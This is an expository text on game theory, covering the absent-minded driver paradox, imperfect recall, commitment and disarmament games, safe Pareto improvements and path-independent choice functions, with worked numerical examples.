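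He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. If he continues with probability p, independently each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an average payoff of 1.25. The slope of the formula, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so that is the best plan, with an average payoff of 4/3. Randomizing helps only because he is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a 1957 result by Isbell, show that a lone player who never meets the same information set twice on one path can always do at least as well with a fixed plan.

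The paradox appears when he reaches an exit. Suppose first that he has no coin and has planned to continue. He thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving the highway seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, more than the 1 he gets from his plan. He has learnt nothing unexpected and still wants the same things, yet he would like to change his plan. But if he would also have changed it at the first exit, he would have left the highway there, so he must be at the first exit now and should continue.

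A coin doesn't remove the problem. Under the best plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. If he makes the trip many times, 3/5 of his arrivals at an exit will be at the first, so he believes with probability 3/5 that this is where he is. Suppose he considers continuing with a new probability q, here and at any exit still to come. He values this at

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

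At his planned q = 2/3 this is 1.6, but at q = 1/3 it is 1.8, so he would like to exit more often than he planned. The only rule he would not want to change, once his beliefs match it, is to continue with probability 4/9. That rule has an average payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is worse than the average payoff of sticking to the original plan.

The calculation counts some consequences twice. Its first term already includes what happens at the second exit if he gets that far, and its second term counts that exit again.

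### Treating each intersection as a separate self

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but they deny any inconsistency. They say that a driver at one exit can decide only what he does there. He knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he can't change what happens there from where he is.

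We can check the original plan on this basis. The driver believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit, and he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit.

- Exiting now gives 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now gives 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other probability passes this test. We can see why by giving the two exits separate probabilities of continuing, p₁ and p₂, which makes the average payoff 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. A small increase in p₁ changes the payoff at the rate 4 − 3p₂, and a small increase in p₂ changes it at the rate −3p₁. A driver who doesn't know which exit he is changing has to add the two effects. When both probabilities equal p, the sum is 4 − 6p, which is the slope he set to zero at the bar.

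The result depends on how he forms his beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on that trip. He would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to change his plan after all.

However, beliefs of that kind can lose him money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a driver takes a road with one exit or a road with two. The exits all look alike, and he always drives past them. If he divides the probabilities by trip, he thinks at each exit that he is equally likely to be on either road, so he will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the road with one exit and loses $1 on the other. Since he takes the bet twice on the longer road, he loses 45 cents on average.

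Even if the driver's beliefs match the frequencies, he values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, although he knew in the bar that he would reach one. Grove and Halpern point out that at the exit he would turn down an offer of 4/3, which he would have thought fair an hour before. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, respond that an absent-minded person's probabilities can change without new information.

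In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that the assumption about control is plausible but see no compelling reason to treat it as the only correct one. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should think that he won't do the same in identical circumstances a mile later. They are more critical of Itzhak Gilboa, who models the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. That game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver could never achieve this, because his two selves would have to behave differently.

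The dispute is about what the driver can control from the road, which the game tree doesn't determine. There is less disagreement about what he should do, since Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call it obvious that he should stick to the best original plan. Later work has often adopted the view of Aumann and colleagues. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, and *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) relies on Aumann and colleagues' interpretation to model a negotiator who accepts offers with the same probability in every round.

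When the driver has no coin, no choice passes their test, because whichever action he plans, he then prefers the other. An online post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, suggests that he could work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out. This always gives the right answer, but it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit, which some readers of the post found unsatisfying.

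### When separate choices reproduce the plan

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if a single player is split into a separate agent for each occasion on which she acts, no agent can gain by deviating alone from an optimal plan, as long as its beliefs about where it is match how often the plan leads there. But a plan can meet this condition without being optimal, as the example of the player who goes left twice shows.

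Tewolde and colleagues describe an absent-minded driver who faces three exits and gets 6 for taking the third and 0 otherwise. If he always exits, he gets 0. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and still get 0, so no single change helps. But if he continued with probability 2/3 each time, he would get 6 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/9 on average.

He would notice this if he thought of changing his action on every occasion at once. Tewolde and colleagues link the two ways of thinking to causal and evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, his choice now has no effect on what he does at the other exits, while in evidential decision theory it is evidence that he makes the same choice at all of them. Always exiting is an equilibrium for causal selves but not for evidential ones. Every change is evaluated by its effect on the payoff expected at the start, which avoids the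 double counting in the driver's second thoughts.

Every optimal plan is an equilibrium for evidential selves, and every equilibrium for evidential selves is one for causal selves. If the player has only one information set, evidential selves always find an optimal plan. The two kinds of selves agree whenever no player is absent-minded. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules out absent-mindedness by assuming that players always know how many actions have been taken. They can still forget which actions those were, so their selves can get stuck going left.

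Those selves get stuck because neither can influence the other. If the self who acts first could also change the second choice, she would switch both choices to right. But control over the future can also undermine a good plan. Suppose dry and wet days are equally likely, and each morning a hiker learns which it will be, then stays at home or sets out. By the time she reaches a fork at noon, she has forgotten the forecast.

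| | stay at home | set out, turn left | set out, turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| wet | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Her best plan is to stay at home on dry days, set out on wet days and turn right at the fork, which gives an average of 3. But on a dry morning, she would rather set out and turn left. If she can change what she does at noon, she will abandon the plan. If she can't, setting out on a dry day would lead to a right turn and a 0, so she stays at home as planned.

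Battigalli (1997) argues that a player in this position can't change her later action, because her later self won't know that the plan has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein reply with the example of an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send an order to fire. Similarly, the hiker might forget the forecast but remember that she decided to turn left.

They also give two conditions under which the problem disappears. The player must never be absent-minded, and whenever a chance event separates two points she can't tell apart, she must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. If both conditions hold, a plan is optimal exactly when she never wants to revise the rest of it. The hiker fails the second condition because she can reach the fork after a dry morning or a wet one, and she could tell those apart at the time.

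With an opponent, there may be no stable plan. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. In any equilibrium, neither she nor the goalkeeper could favour a side. But if she tosses a coin both times, her choices often clash, and she could raise her average payoff from 0 to 1 by always choosing left. The goalkeeper would then start diving left. Tossing one coin in advance and following it both times would give an equilibrium, but she would have to remember the result. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that the usual guarantee of an equilibrium fails in games with imperfect recall. However, an equilibrium among causal selves always exists.

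### What memory is worth

AI researchers are interested in forgetful players because they sometimes build them. Tewolde and colleagues mention poker programs designed to forget unimportant details of earlier play, which leaves more capacity to analyse the current position. An AI system may also have to act in the real world without knowing what it did in a test.

Finding the best plan for such a player is hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that it amounts to maximizing a polynomial, as with the driver's 4p − 3p², and that every polynomial over the same kind of domain arises from some decision problem. Deciding even approximately whether a single player can reach a given payoff is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. An approximate equilibrium among causal selves is much easier to find if great precision isn't needed, but the resulting plan isn't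 guaranteed to be good.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures what a player loses by forgetting. It compares her payoff in the original game with her payoff if she remembers everything she once knew and did but learns nothing else. If the absent-minded driver could remember passing an exit, he would get home every time. His payoff would rise from 4/3 to 4, and the ratio of the two, 3, is his value of recall. Counting other information would overstate the value of recall. In one example, a player's best average payoff rises from 2/3 to 3/2 with perfect memory, and to 2 if she also sees a chance result she never knew.

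They show that when a single player follows an optimal plan, forgetting lowers her payoff only if the game involves absent-mindedness or chance events. The player who chooses left or right twice, for example, still gets 2 if she follows the best plan. But when a player can remember only some things, deciding which ones to remember is NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the best plan for every version of the game.

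With more than one player, a better memory can make everyone worse off. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering letting an investment bot called Bobble manage a small sum of money, beginning with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a little compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps all the money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over does best to cooperate both times, because an attempt to cheat would probably happen during the trial. Alice can work this out, so she invests and both profit. A Bobble with perfect recall would cooperate during the trial and then take the money, so Alice doesn't invest and neither gains anything.

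## Committing when another player can see it

Bobble did better with a worse memory because Alice knew about it and changed her own decision. Thomas Schelling made the same point about options in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A player can gain by visibly giving one up, because this can change how others behave. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) gives the examples of a general who burns the bridge behind his troops and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain amount.

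In a 1934 model of competing firms, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg argued that a firm benefits from committing to its output before a rival chooses. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits to 6 units, the other does best to make 3. The price is then 3, so the committed firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. But once the rival has settled on 3, the committed firm would rather make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. If it could still cut back, the rival would have no reason to expect the 6 units, so the commitment has to be irrevocable.

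### Giving up the better option

In the next game, the leader chooses a row and the follower a column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top gives the leader one point more than Bottom whatever the follower does, so she plays Top if they choose at the same time. His best response is Left, which gives her 2 points and him 1. Top and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where no player gains by changing only their own choice.

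Now suppose the leader deletes Top and the follower sees this. He plays Right, so she gets 3 and he gets 2. Deleting Top lowers the payoff she can guarantee from 2 to 1. She gains only because it changes the follower's best reply, and she would be worse off if he played Left anyway.

She can do better still by committing to a random choice. If she plays Top with probability p, the follower gets p from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right, so Right is at least as good for him as long as p is no more than 2/3. When he plays Right, she gets

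4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p.

She therefore wants the largest p at which he still plays Right. At p = 2/3 she gets 11/3, or about 3.67, provided he breaks the tie in her favour. If she doesn't want to rely on that, she can choose p = 0.66 and get 3.66. At p = 2/3 the follower gets 2/3, less than the 1 he had before anyone committed. Simply deleting Top, by contrast, had helped both players.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that, apart from special cases with ties, a leader who can commit to any random choice has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous choices. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, again apart from special cases, if her best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's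 best reply form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the example, Bottom and Right are not an equilibrium, because the leader would rather switch to Top. As long as the follower strictly prefers Right, she can do better than committing to Bottom alone by mixing in a little Top, because he will still reply with Right.

A mixed commitment, such as playing Top two times in three, can't be made by deleting rows from the original table, because deletion can only leave Top, Bottom or both. It can be made by deleting rows from a larger table. Let the leader roll a die, and let each row be a rule that assigns Top or Bottom to each of the six faces. There are 2⁶ = 64 such rows, and each column pairs a face with one of the follower's choices. Keeping only the row "Top on 1 to 4, Bottom on 5 or 6" is then an ordinary commitment, although the frame doesn't include the fact that the die is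 fair. The follower has to know the rule without seeing the roll. If he saw the roll, he would play Left against Top and Right against Bottom, and the leader's average would fall to 7/3.

### The full sum as a follower who can see

The sum of the leader committed to Top and the leader committed to Bottom has a column for every pair of replies. If E is the set {Left, Right}, the sum's environment is E × E.

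| | Left either way | Left after Top, Right after Bottom | Right after Top, Left after Bottom | Right either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

When we rebuilt an agent from its commitments, we had to cut the sum down to its diagonal, which here consists of the two "either way" columns. The diagonal describes a follower who can't see the commitment and so must act the same way in both cases. A follower who can see it can choose a response to each commitment separately, so all four columns are possible and the leader should use the full sum.

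Top is better than Bottom in both columns of the diagonal. In the full sum, Bottom is better in the column "Left after Top, Right after Bottom", where it gives the leader 3 and Top gives 2. That column is the follower's best plan because it contains his best reply to each row. Game theorists select this plan by adding the follower's payoffs to the table and assuming that he acts on them. In the frame, this assumption deletes the other three columns and raises the leader's best guarantee from 2 to 3. The higher guarantee therefore depends on the follower both seeing the leader's move and replying in his own interest.

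If the leader may also stay uncommitted, we add a third part that contains both rows. The sum then has four rows. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 columns, because the follower needs a reply to "Top only", to "Bottom only" and to "no commitment". Within the uncommitted part, he still can't see which row she picks.

More generally, the sum can have one part for each subset of options the leader can commit to. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study leaders who can commit only to certain subsets. If the available subsets divide the leader's range of actions into successive intervals, her payoff lies between what she would get with no commitment and what she would get if she could commit to any single action.

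### Both players restrict themselves at once

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) introduced games in which all players commit simultaneously. Each player keeps a subset of her strategies and deletes the rest. The players then see which strategies remain and play the reduced game. A combination of strategies can be the outcome if it is a Nash equilibrium of the reduced game and no player could gain by keeping a different subset, given the equilibrium that would follow.

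In the game with Top and Bottom, both 3, 2 and 2, 1 are possible results. The players reach 3, 2 if the leader deletes Top and the follower deletes nothing. They reach 2, 1 if the leader keeps only Top and the follower keeps only Left. Neither gains by changing this alone, because the other has only one action left and can't react. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, analyzes the same game with one point less for the row player in every cell, and notes that a Nash equilibrium without random choices always survives in this way. The power to commit therefore adds results without ruling out the old ones.

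Renou's main theorem fully describes the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, players normally defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The theorem implies that if players can delete strategies beforehand, the outcome can be efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse.

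Ishii shows that letting players choose their deletions at random can change the outcome of a game. In a game where each player has five actions, fixed deletions lead only to payoffs of 1 or 2 for both players. If each player draws at random from three possible deletions, their average payoffs are 5 and 3. A second game has no equilibrium with fixed deletions. If the row player gives up her third action, the column player wants to keep only his first, but then she would rather have kept her third.

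### Commitments on a continuous scale

Bade and colleagues consider two players who each choose a number, such as an output or a tax rate, from an interval. Each player's payoff has a single peak in her own number. The players simultaneously choose smaller intervals to keep, and then each picks a number from her own interval.

The main theorem greatly reduces the number of commitments to check. If any pair of intervals leads to some result in equilibrium, so does a pair in which one player keeps a single number and the other rules out everything on one side of his best reply to that number. There are only four such pairs for each result.

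Suppose the first firm rules out every output except 5, and the second rules out anything below 3.5, its best reply to 5. If the first firm had chosen more than 5, the second could not have cut its output in response, and the lower price would have left the first firm earning less. If the first firm had chosen less than 5, the second would have produced more. The first firm therefore does best at exactly 5, and the two earn 17.5 and 12.25. The same construction works for any output of the first firm between 4, the level with simultaneous choices, and 6, the level Stackelberg's leader would choose.

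The firms could earn more together than they do in any of these results. With a total output of 6 they would share 36, but their joint profit here is never above 32. Bade and colleagues prove that when payoffs are smooth, the results players can reach through such commitments are inefficient except in special cases or at the edge of the players' ranges.

They can still be improvements. In one example, two countries compete for capital that can move freely, and each gains by taxing it slightly less than the other does, so both taxes end up too low. A treaty that restricts each country to a range of rates can make both better off, though the outcome is never fully efficient. In another example, the Nash equilibrium pays the players about 1.33 and −19.52. If player 1 promises to choose at least 8/9 and player 2 settles on 1/9, they get about 1.78 and −17.79. Simply letting one player move first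 would not have helped both, whichever player it was.

Bade and colleagues also prove that further rounds of commitment change nothing in their setting, but this result doesn't carry over to games with a finite number of actions. In Ishii's game with five actions, four rounds allow the players to reach payoffs of 9 and 10. The row player deletes her most tempting action, the column player deletes the two actions the row player feared, and each then has a reason to delete more. Dutta and Ishii (2016), in *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination*, let the players determine the number of rounds. They find a single, efficient outcome for some games in which players mainly need to coordinate.

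### Disarming in turns

In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), two players instead take turns deleting their own strategies. On each turn, a player either removes some of her strategies or says "Play", after which both choose simultaneously from what is left. Countries that give up weapons in stages are in this position, and so are companies that agree step by step not to use their patents against each other.

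Turn-taking helps in a prisoner's dilemma with a third action, called Painful:

| | Defect | Cooperate | Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Cooperate | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0 |
| Painful | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Defect is best for each player whatever the other does, so without commitments both get 1. Suppose the row player deletes her Defect action. If the column player then says "Play", he defects, she plays Painful, and both get 0.5. If he deletes Defect too, Cooperate becomes the best action for both, and they each get 3. He therefore deletes it, and because she can foresee this, she is willing to go first. Nobody ends up playing Painful, but having it available makes it safe for her to delete Defect first. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which has no Painful action, the other player would just exploit a player who gave up Defect.

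The general test uses a player's security level, which is the highest average payoff she can guarantee herself when she may choose at random. A sequence of deletions is possible in equilibrium exactly when, on each turn, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than her final payoff. If a player departs from the plan, the other can respond by limiting her to that level. The test is easy to apply to a given sequence, but there are many sequences. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether disarmament can lead to a desired outcome is NP-complete, even with three rounds. With two rounds it is easy, because each player has to make all her deletions at once.

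Their results are more encouraging when players can limit the probability of an action instead of deleting it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs for Cooperate and Defect as above, let p be the highest probability with which a player may defect and q the highest for her opponent. Both will defect as often as they can, so she gets

3 + p − 3q.

Suppose the players are aiming for a payoff of 3 each and both limits start at 1. The row player can lower hers to 1/3. If the column player stopped there, he would get 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so he has nothing to gain from stopping. He can then lower his limit to 1/9, she can lower hers to 1/27, and so on, with both limits approaching zero. This fails if the players know which round is last, because the player due to make the last cut would not make it. Deng and Conitzer suggest tossing a coin after every step to decide whether the players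 must stop, so that neither knows in advance which cut is last.

They prove that if this process may go on indefinitely, players can reach at least any pair of payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than her security level. Players can come close in a limited number of rounds. The limit on a probability can also represent a limit on a quantity, such as the share of an army that a country may send. *Disarmament Games With Resource* extends the model to players who give up a resource and therefore every strategy that uses it.

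### When both commit to the same prize

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dare | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If only one driver can commit, she deletes Swerve from her options. The other driver sees this and swerves, and the driver who committed gets 4. If both delete Swerve before seeing what the other has done, they crash and each gets 0. Each driver's commitment would have raised her payoff if the other could still have responded by swerving, but neither could because both committed at the same moment. Two negotiators who each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of the same money have the same problem.

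The option to commit can make both drivers worse off even if they foresee the danger. Without that option, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability 1/2, gets 2 on average and crashes one time in four. Suppose the drivers play that equilibrium whenever neither has committed, but each may first commit by deleting Swerve, without seeing the other's decision. A driver who commits gets 4 if the other has not committed and 0 otherwise. A driver who doesn't commit gets an average of 2 if the other hasn't committed either, and 1 otherwise. If each commits with probability 2/3, both choices are worth 4/3, so this is an equilibrium. The average payoff falls from 2 to 4/3, and the chance of a crash rises from 25 to about 47 per cent. Other equilibria, in which one driver commits and the other doesn't, avoid the crash, but the drivers would have to agree on who gives way.

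One reply is to make the commitment conditional. Each driver could give her car the instruction "swerve if the other car has this same instruction, and otherwise dare". If both do so, they get 3 each. A driver who used any other instruction would face a car that dares, and would get at most 1. But two drivers who want to cooperate would crash if they worded their instructions differently. A milder version swerves with probability 1/2 when the instructions don't match. Anyone who departs from it gets 2, still less than 3, and two mismatched cars of this kind crash only one time in four.

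Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, show that such conditional commitments can achieve essentially any payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than she could secure alone. One possibility is 3 for each driver. Another is for the first driver to dare nine times in ten while the other swerves, and for them to swap roles the tenth time, which gives them 3.7 and 1.3 on average. Each driver can therefore insist on a conditional commitment that favours her, so the conflict over who gives way becomes one over which agreement to accept.

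The drivers may not agree on which arrangements are improvements. If each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 4. No agreement can give both that much, since the payoffs never add up to more than 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that drivers would have a reason to claim they expected the other to give way even if they didn't.

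### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that don't require anyone to predict how the original game would have gone. In their main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to claim the desert or yield it.

| | army, claim | army, yield | no army, claim | no army, yield |
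|---|---|---|---|---|
| army, claim | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| army, yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| no army, claim | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| no army, yield | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries leave the decision to representatives whose judgement they trust. Both representatives will raise an army, because having one is always better than not having one. If both then claim the desert, the countries go to war. The countries don't know how likely a war is.

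If they agree only to forbid armies, claiming is better than yielding whatever the other side does, so both representatives claim and each country gets 1. That is better than war, but the deletion is not safe, because a country whose representative would have won the desert unopposed loses a point.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to change the representatives' aims as well. The countries forbid armies and tell both representatives to treat two competing claims as if they were worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face this game:

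| | claim | yield |
|---|---|---|
| claim | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has the same numbers as the part of the original game in which both sides have armies, so the representatives should play it the same way. If one country would have won the desert in the original game, it still does. But if both claim the desert, the countries actually get 1 each instead of a war. Each country is at least as well off as before in every case, so the agreement is a safe Pareto improvement. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise either could gain by secretly keeping its army.

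This argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option when another is strictly better in every case, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The assumption about names is plausible for careful strategists, but it could fail if the representatives relied on a custom that applies to armies and not to peaceful claims. If they play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each claims with probability 1/4, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the countries can see that they should sign without assuming this equilibrium.

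Sometimes one player can make such an improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two people each send a robot to work on one of two projects, and the robots share a resource. The first robot's owner gains if her robot steals from the resource, so the second robot guards the resource, which slows both robots down. The first owner can order her robot not to steal, and to value each combination of projects as it would if it were stealing from a guarded resource. The second robot then has no reason to stand guard, and the choice of projects has the same structure as before. As with Top and Bottom, the owner gains by giving up a dominant option where the other player can see her do it.

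Finding a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete. It can also be hard for a player to prove to others what it has told a representative to value. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore considers commitments that others can check afterwards, including promises never to use certain actions. If the payoffs stay the same, ruling out actions is safe only when the remaining game has a suitable structure, and deciding whether any safe promise of this kind exists is also NP-complete.

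Another approach keeps the original strategies and replaces only the bad results. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each player submits a program with a renegotiation rule added. If both programs contain the rule and would otherwise reach an inefficient result, they switch to one that is better for both players. The improvement is measured against fixed default programs. In Chicken, a rule that turned every crash into two swerves would make daring the better default against any opponent. A driver who would have won 4 against a cautious opponent might then get only 3. Changing the representatives' aims in the desert avoids this because it preserves their reasons for yielding.

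Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a new game in which each player writes a word on a slip of paper. The players commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of words. They choose these actions so that the new game has the same structure as the original and gives every player at least as high a payoff. They may also commit to paying each other.

Payments alone don't help in the Chicken game above. Both drivers swerving already gives the highest total, 6, so the corresponding result has to stay at 3, 3. Each driver's other payoffs are 0, 1 and 4, and rescaling them around 3 lowers either the 4 or both the 0 and the 1.

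An outside investor can solve the problem. The drivers commit to swerving whatever is written on the slips, so nobody crashes, and then to dividing the 6 points so that each gets what she would have got if the slips had been real moves. If both slips are marked "dare", each driver keeps nothing and all 6 points are left over. If only one is, 1 point is left over, and if both are marked "swerve", nothing is. The drivers sell the right to these leftovers in advance. An investor who expects each slip to be marked "dare" half the time values the right at (0 + 1 + 1 + 6)/4 = 2. If he pays that much, each driver gets one point more than in the original game, whatever happens.

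The investor bears the risk, and only he needs to estimate probabilities. The scheme also requires that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, that the investor can't influence what they write, and that they learn nothing about each other from the price. Under mild conditions on the investor's beliefs, it works for almost any game in which the total payoff can vary.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the methods that need no investor on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But if a game has several safe improvements, the players still have to agree on one. Payments generally made this harder, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other.

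## Splitting preferences as well as options

A frame doesn't include what its agent wants, so the games in the last section needed payoffs as well as a table. Economists have also looked for ways to split preferences. They usually start from an agent's choices and ask which collection of simpler choosers, each with its own preferences, would make the same choices.

### A shortlist made of favourites

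Suppose a couple is considering three flats. Flat x is the cheapest and smallest, z is the dearest and largest, and y is in between. One of them cares only about price and ranks the flats x, y, z. The other cares only about size and ranks them z, y, x. Their shortlist contains each person's favourite among the flats available:

| available | favourite by price | favourite by size | shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
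| x, y | x | y | x, y |
| x, z | x | z | x, z |
| y, z | y | z | y, z |
| x, y, z | x | z | x, z |

Flat y makes the shortlist when compared with x or z alone, but not when all three are compared. No single ranking produces this pattern, even with ties, because y would have to tie with both x and z. All three would then tie, and y would stay on the shortlist.

The shortlists are still consistent in a weaker sense, which the economist Charles Plott called path independence. Let C be a rule that picks a subset C(X) from every set of items X. The rule is path independent if

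C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y)

for all X and Y. The couple can go through the flats on one website, keep only the shortlist, add the flats from another website and choose again. They end up with the same shortlist as if they had looked at everything together. For example, x and y both survive a first round, and adding z then leaves x and z.

A buyer takes the middle-priced flat when there are three and the cheaper one when there are two. Flat x is the cheapest, y is in the middle and z is the most expensive. If she sees all three together, she takes y. If she first chooses between x and y, she keeps x, and she keeps it again when she then chooses between x and z. Her choice depends on whether she considers the flats all at once or two at a time.

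Aizerman and Malishevski proved in 1981 that on a finite set, a choice rule is path independent exactly when its choices are the union of the best items under several linear orders (rankings without ties). *Choice and Market Design* (2021) calls such a rule maximizer-collecting.

One direction has a short proof. Under any one of the orders, the best item in X ∪ Y comes from X or Y. If it comes from X, it is also the best item in X, so it is in C(X). Either way, it is in C(X) ∪ Y, and it is still the best item there because that set is a subset of X ∪ Y. Each order therefore picks the same item from both sets.

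The converse uses two properties that *Choice functions on posets* (Danilov, 2021) calls heredity and outcast. Heredity means that if the rule chooses an item from a set, it also chooses that item from any subset containing it. Outcast means that removing rejected items doesn't change the choice. *Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences* (2025) credits Aizerman and Malishevski with showing that path independence is equivalent to the two properties together.

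Suppose the rule always chooses at least one item. We can build orders by starting with all the items and repeatedly taking out one that the rule chooses from those remaining. The collection of all such orders reproduces the rule:

1. Let a be the best item in S under one of these orders. When we took out a, everything in S was still there and the rule chose a, so by heredity it also chooses a from S.
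2. Now suppose the rule chooses a from S. We need an order that takes out a before the rest of S. As long as the rule doesn't choose a from the remaining items, it must choose something outside S, since otherwise outcast would make its choice the same as its choice from S, which includes a. We take out that outside item and repeat. After finitely many steps the rule chooses a.

### Are the orders real people?

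In this theory, anyone who knows the parts' orders can work out every choice the whole makes, but different sets of orders can produce the same choices. For the flats, the construction gives four orders: x, y, z; x, z, y; z, x, y; and z, y, x. The couple's own two orders produce the same shortlists, so we can't tell from them whether a third person with the ranking x, z, y also had a say.

The collection of all the orders one can build this way is unique, and it contains every order that could belong to any collection with the same choices. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* also constructs a canonical collection for each rule. But there may be more than one smallest collection. For example, three people, each with a different favourite flat, could together produce the choices of someone who always keeps everything on offer. How each of them ranks the other two flats doesn't affect those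 choices, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such trios.

Economists who study matching markets use these orders to describe employers. *Affinely representable lattices, stable matchings, and choice functions* (2020) suggests thinking of a firm as a collection of positions with their own preferences, and of a worker as a collection of personas. A position's preferences can conflict with the firm's. Suppose a firm has two vacancies, ranks three applicants a, b, c and hires the best two available. The only pair of orders that produces its choices is a, c, b and b, c, a. The position whose favourite is a ranks c above b, although the firm prefers b to c, because if a doesn't apply, the other position takes b and this one must take c.

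With a fourth applicant d, whom the firm ranks last, it takes three orders to describe the firm's choices, even though it has only two jobs. If there were only two orders, the position that takes a would have to take c instead of d when a is missing, and the position that takes b would have to do the same when b is missing. Both positions would therefore prefer c to d, so if only c and d applied, both would choose c and one vacancy would stay open.

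We can also explain the choices without splitting the agent. *Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences* shows that a rule is path independent exactly when it maximises an ordinally concave utility function over whole sets. For instance, one person would make the same shortlists as the couple if they liked the pair x and z best, then the other two pairs, and disliked having all three on the list. The theorem therefore shows when we can describe an agent as several selves, but showing that the selves exist would take other evidence.

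### Keeping options open for a later self

Someone who books a restaurant months ahead commits to a menu now and chooses a dish from it later. If she knows what she will want, a menu is worth as much to her as its best dish, so a menu with fish and steak can't be better than both a menu with only fish and one with only steak. If she prefers the longer menu to each of the shorter ones, she must be unsure what she will feel like eating.

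David Kreps (1979) showed that under mild conditions, including that a longer menu is never worse, one can represent such a person as if she had a list of possible later preferences. With U(b, s) for the value of dish b to the later self s, she ranks each menu by

V(menu) = the sum over all s of (the largest U(b, s) for any b in the menu).

Like the person who looks out of the window before deciding whether to take an umbrella, she will learn the state before she acts. But here the state is her own taste, and an observer has to infer the possible states from how she ranks menus.

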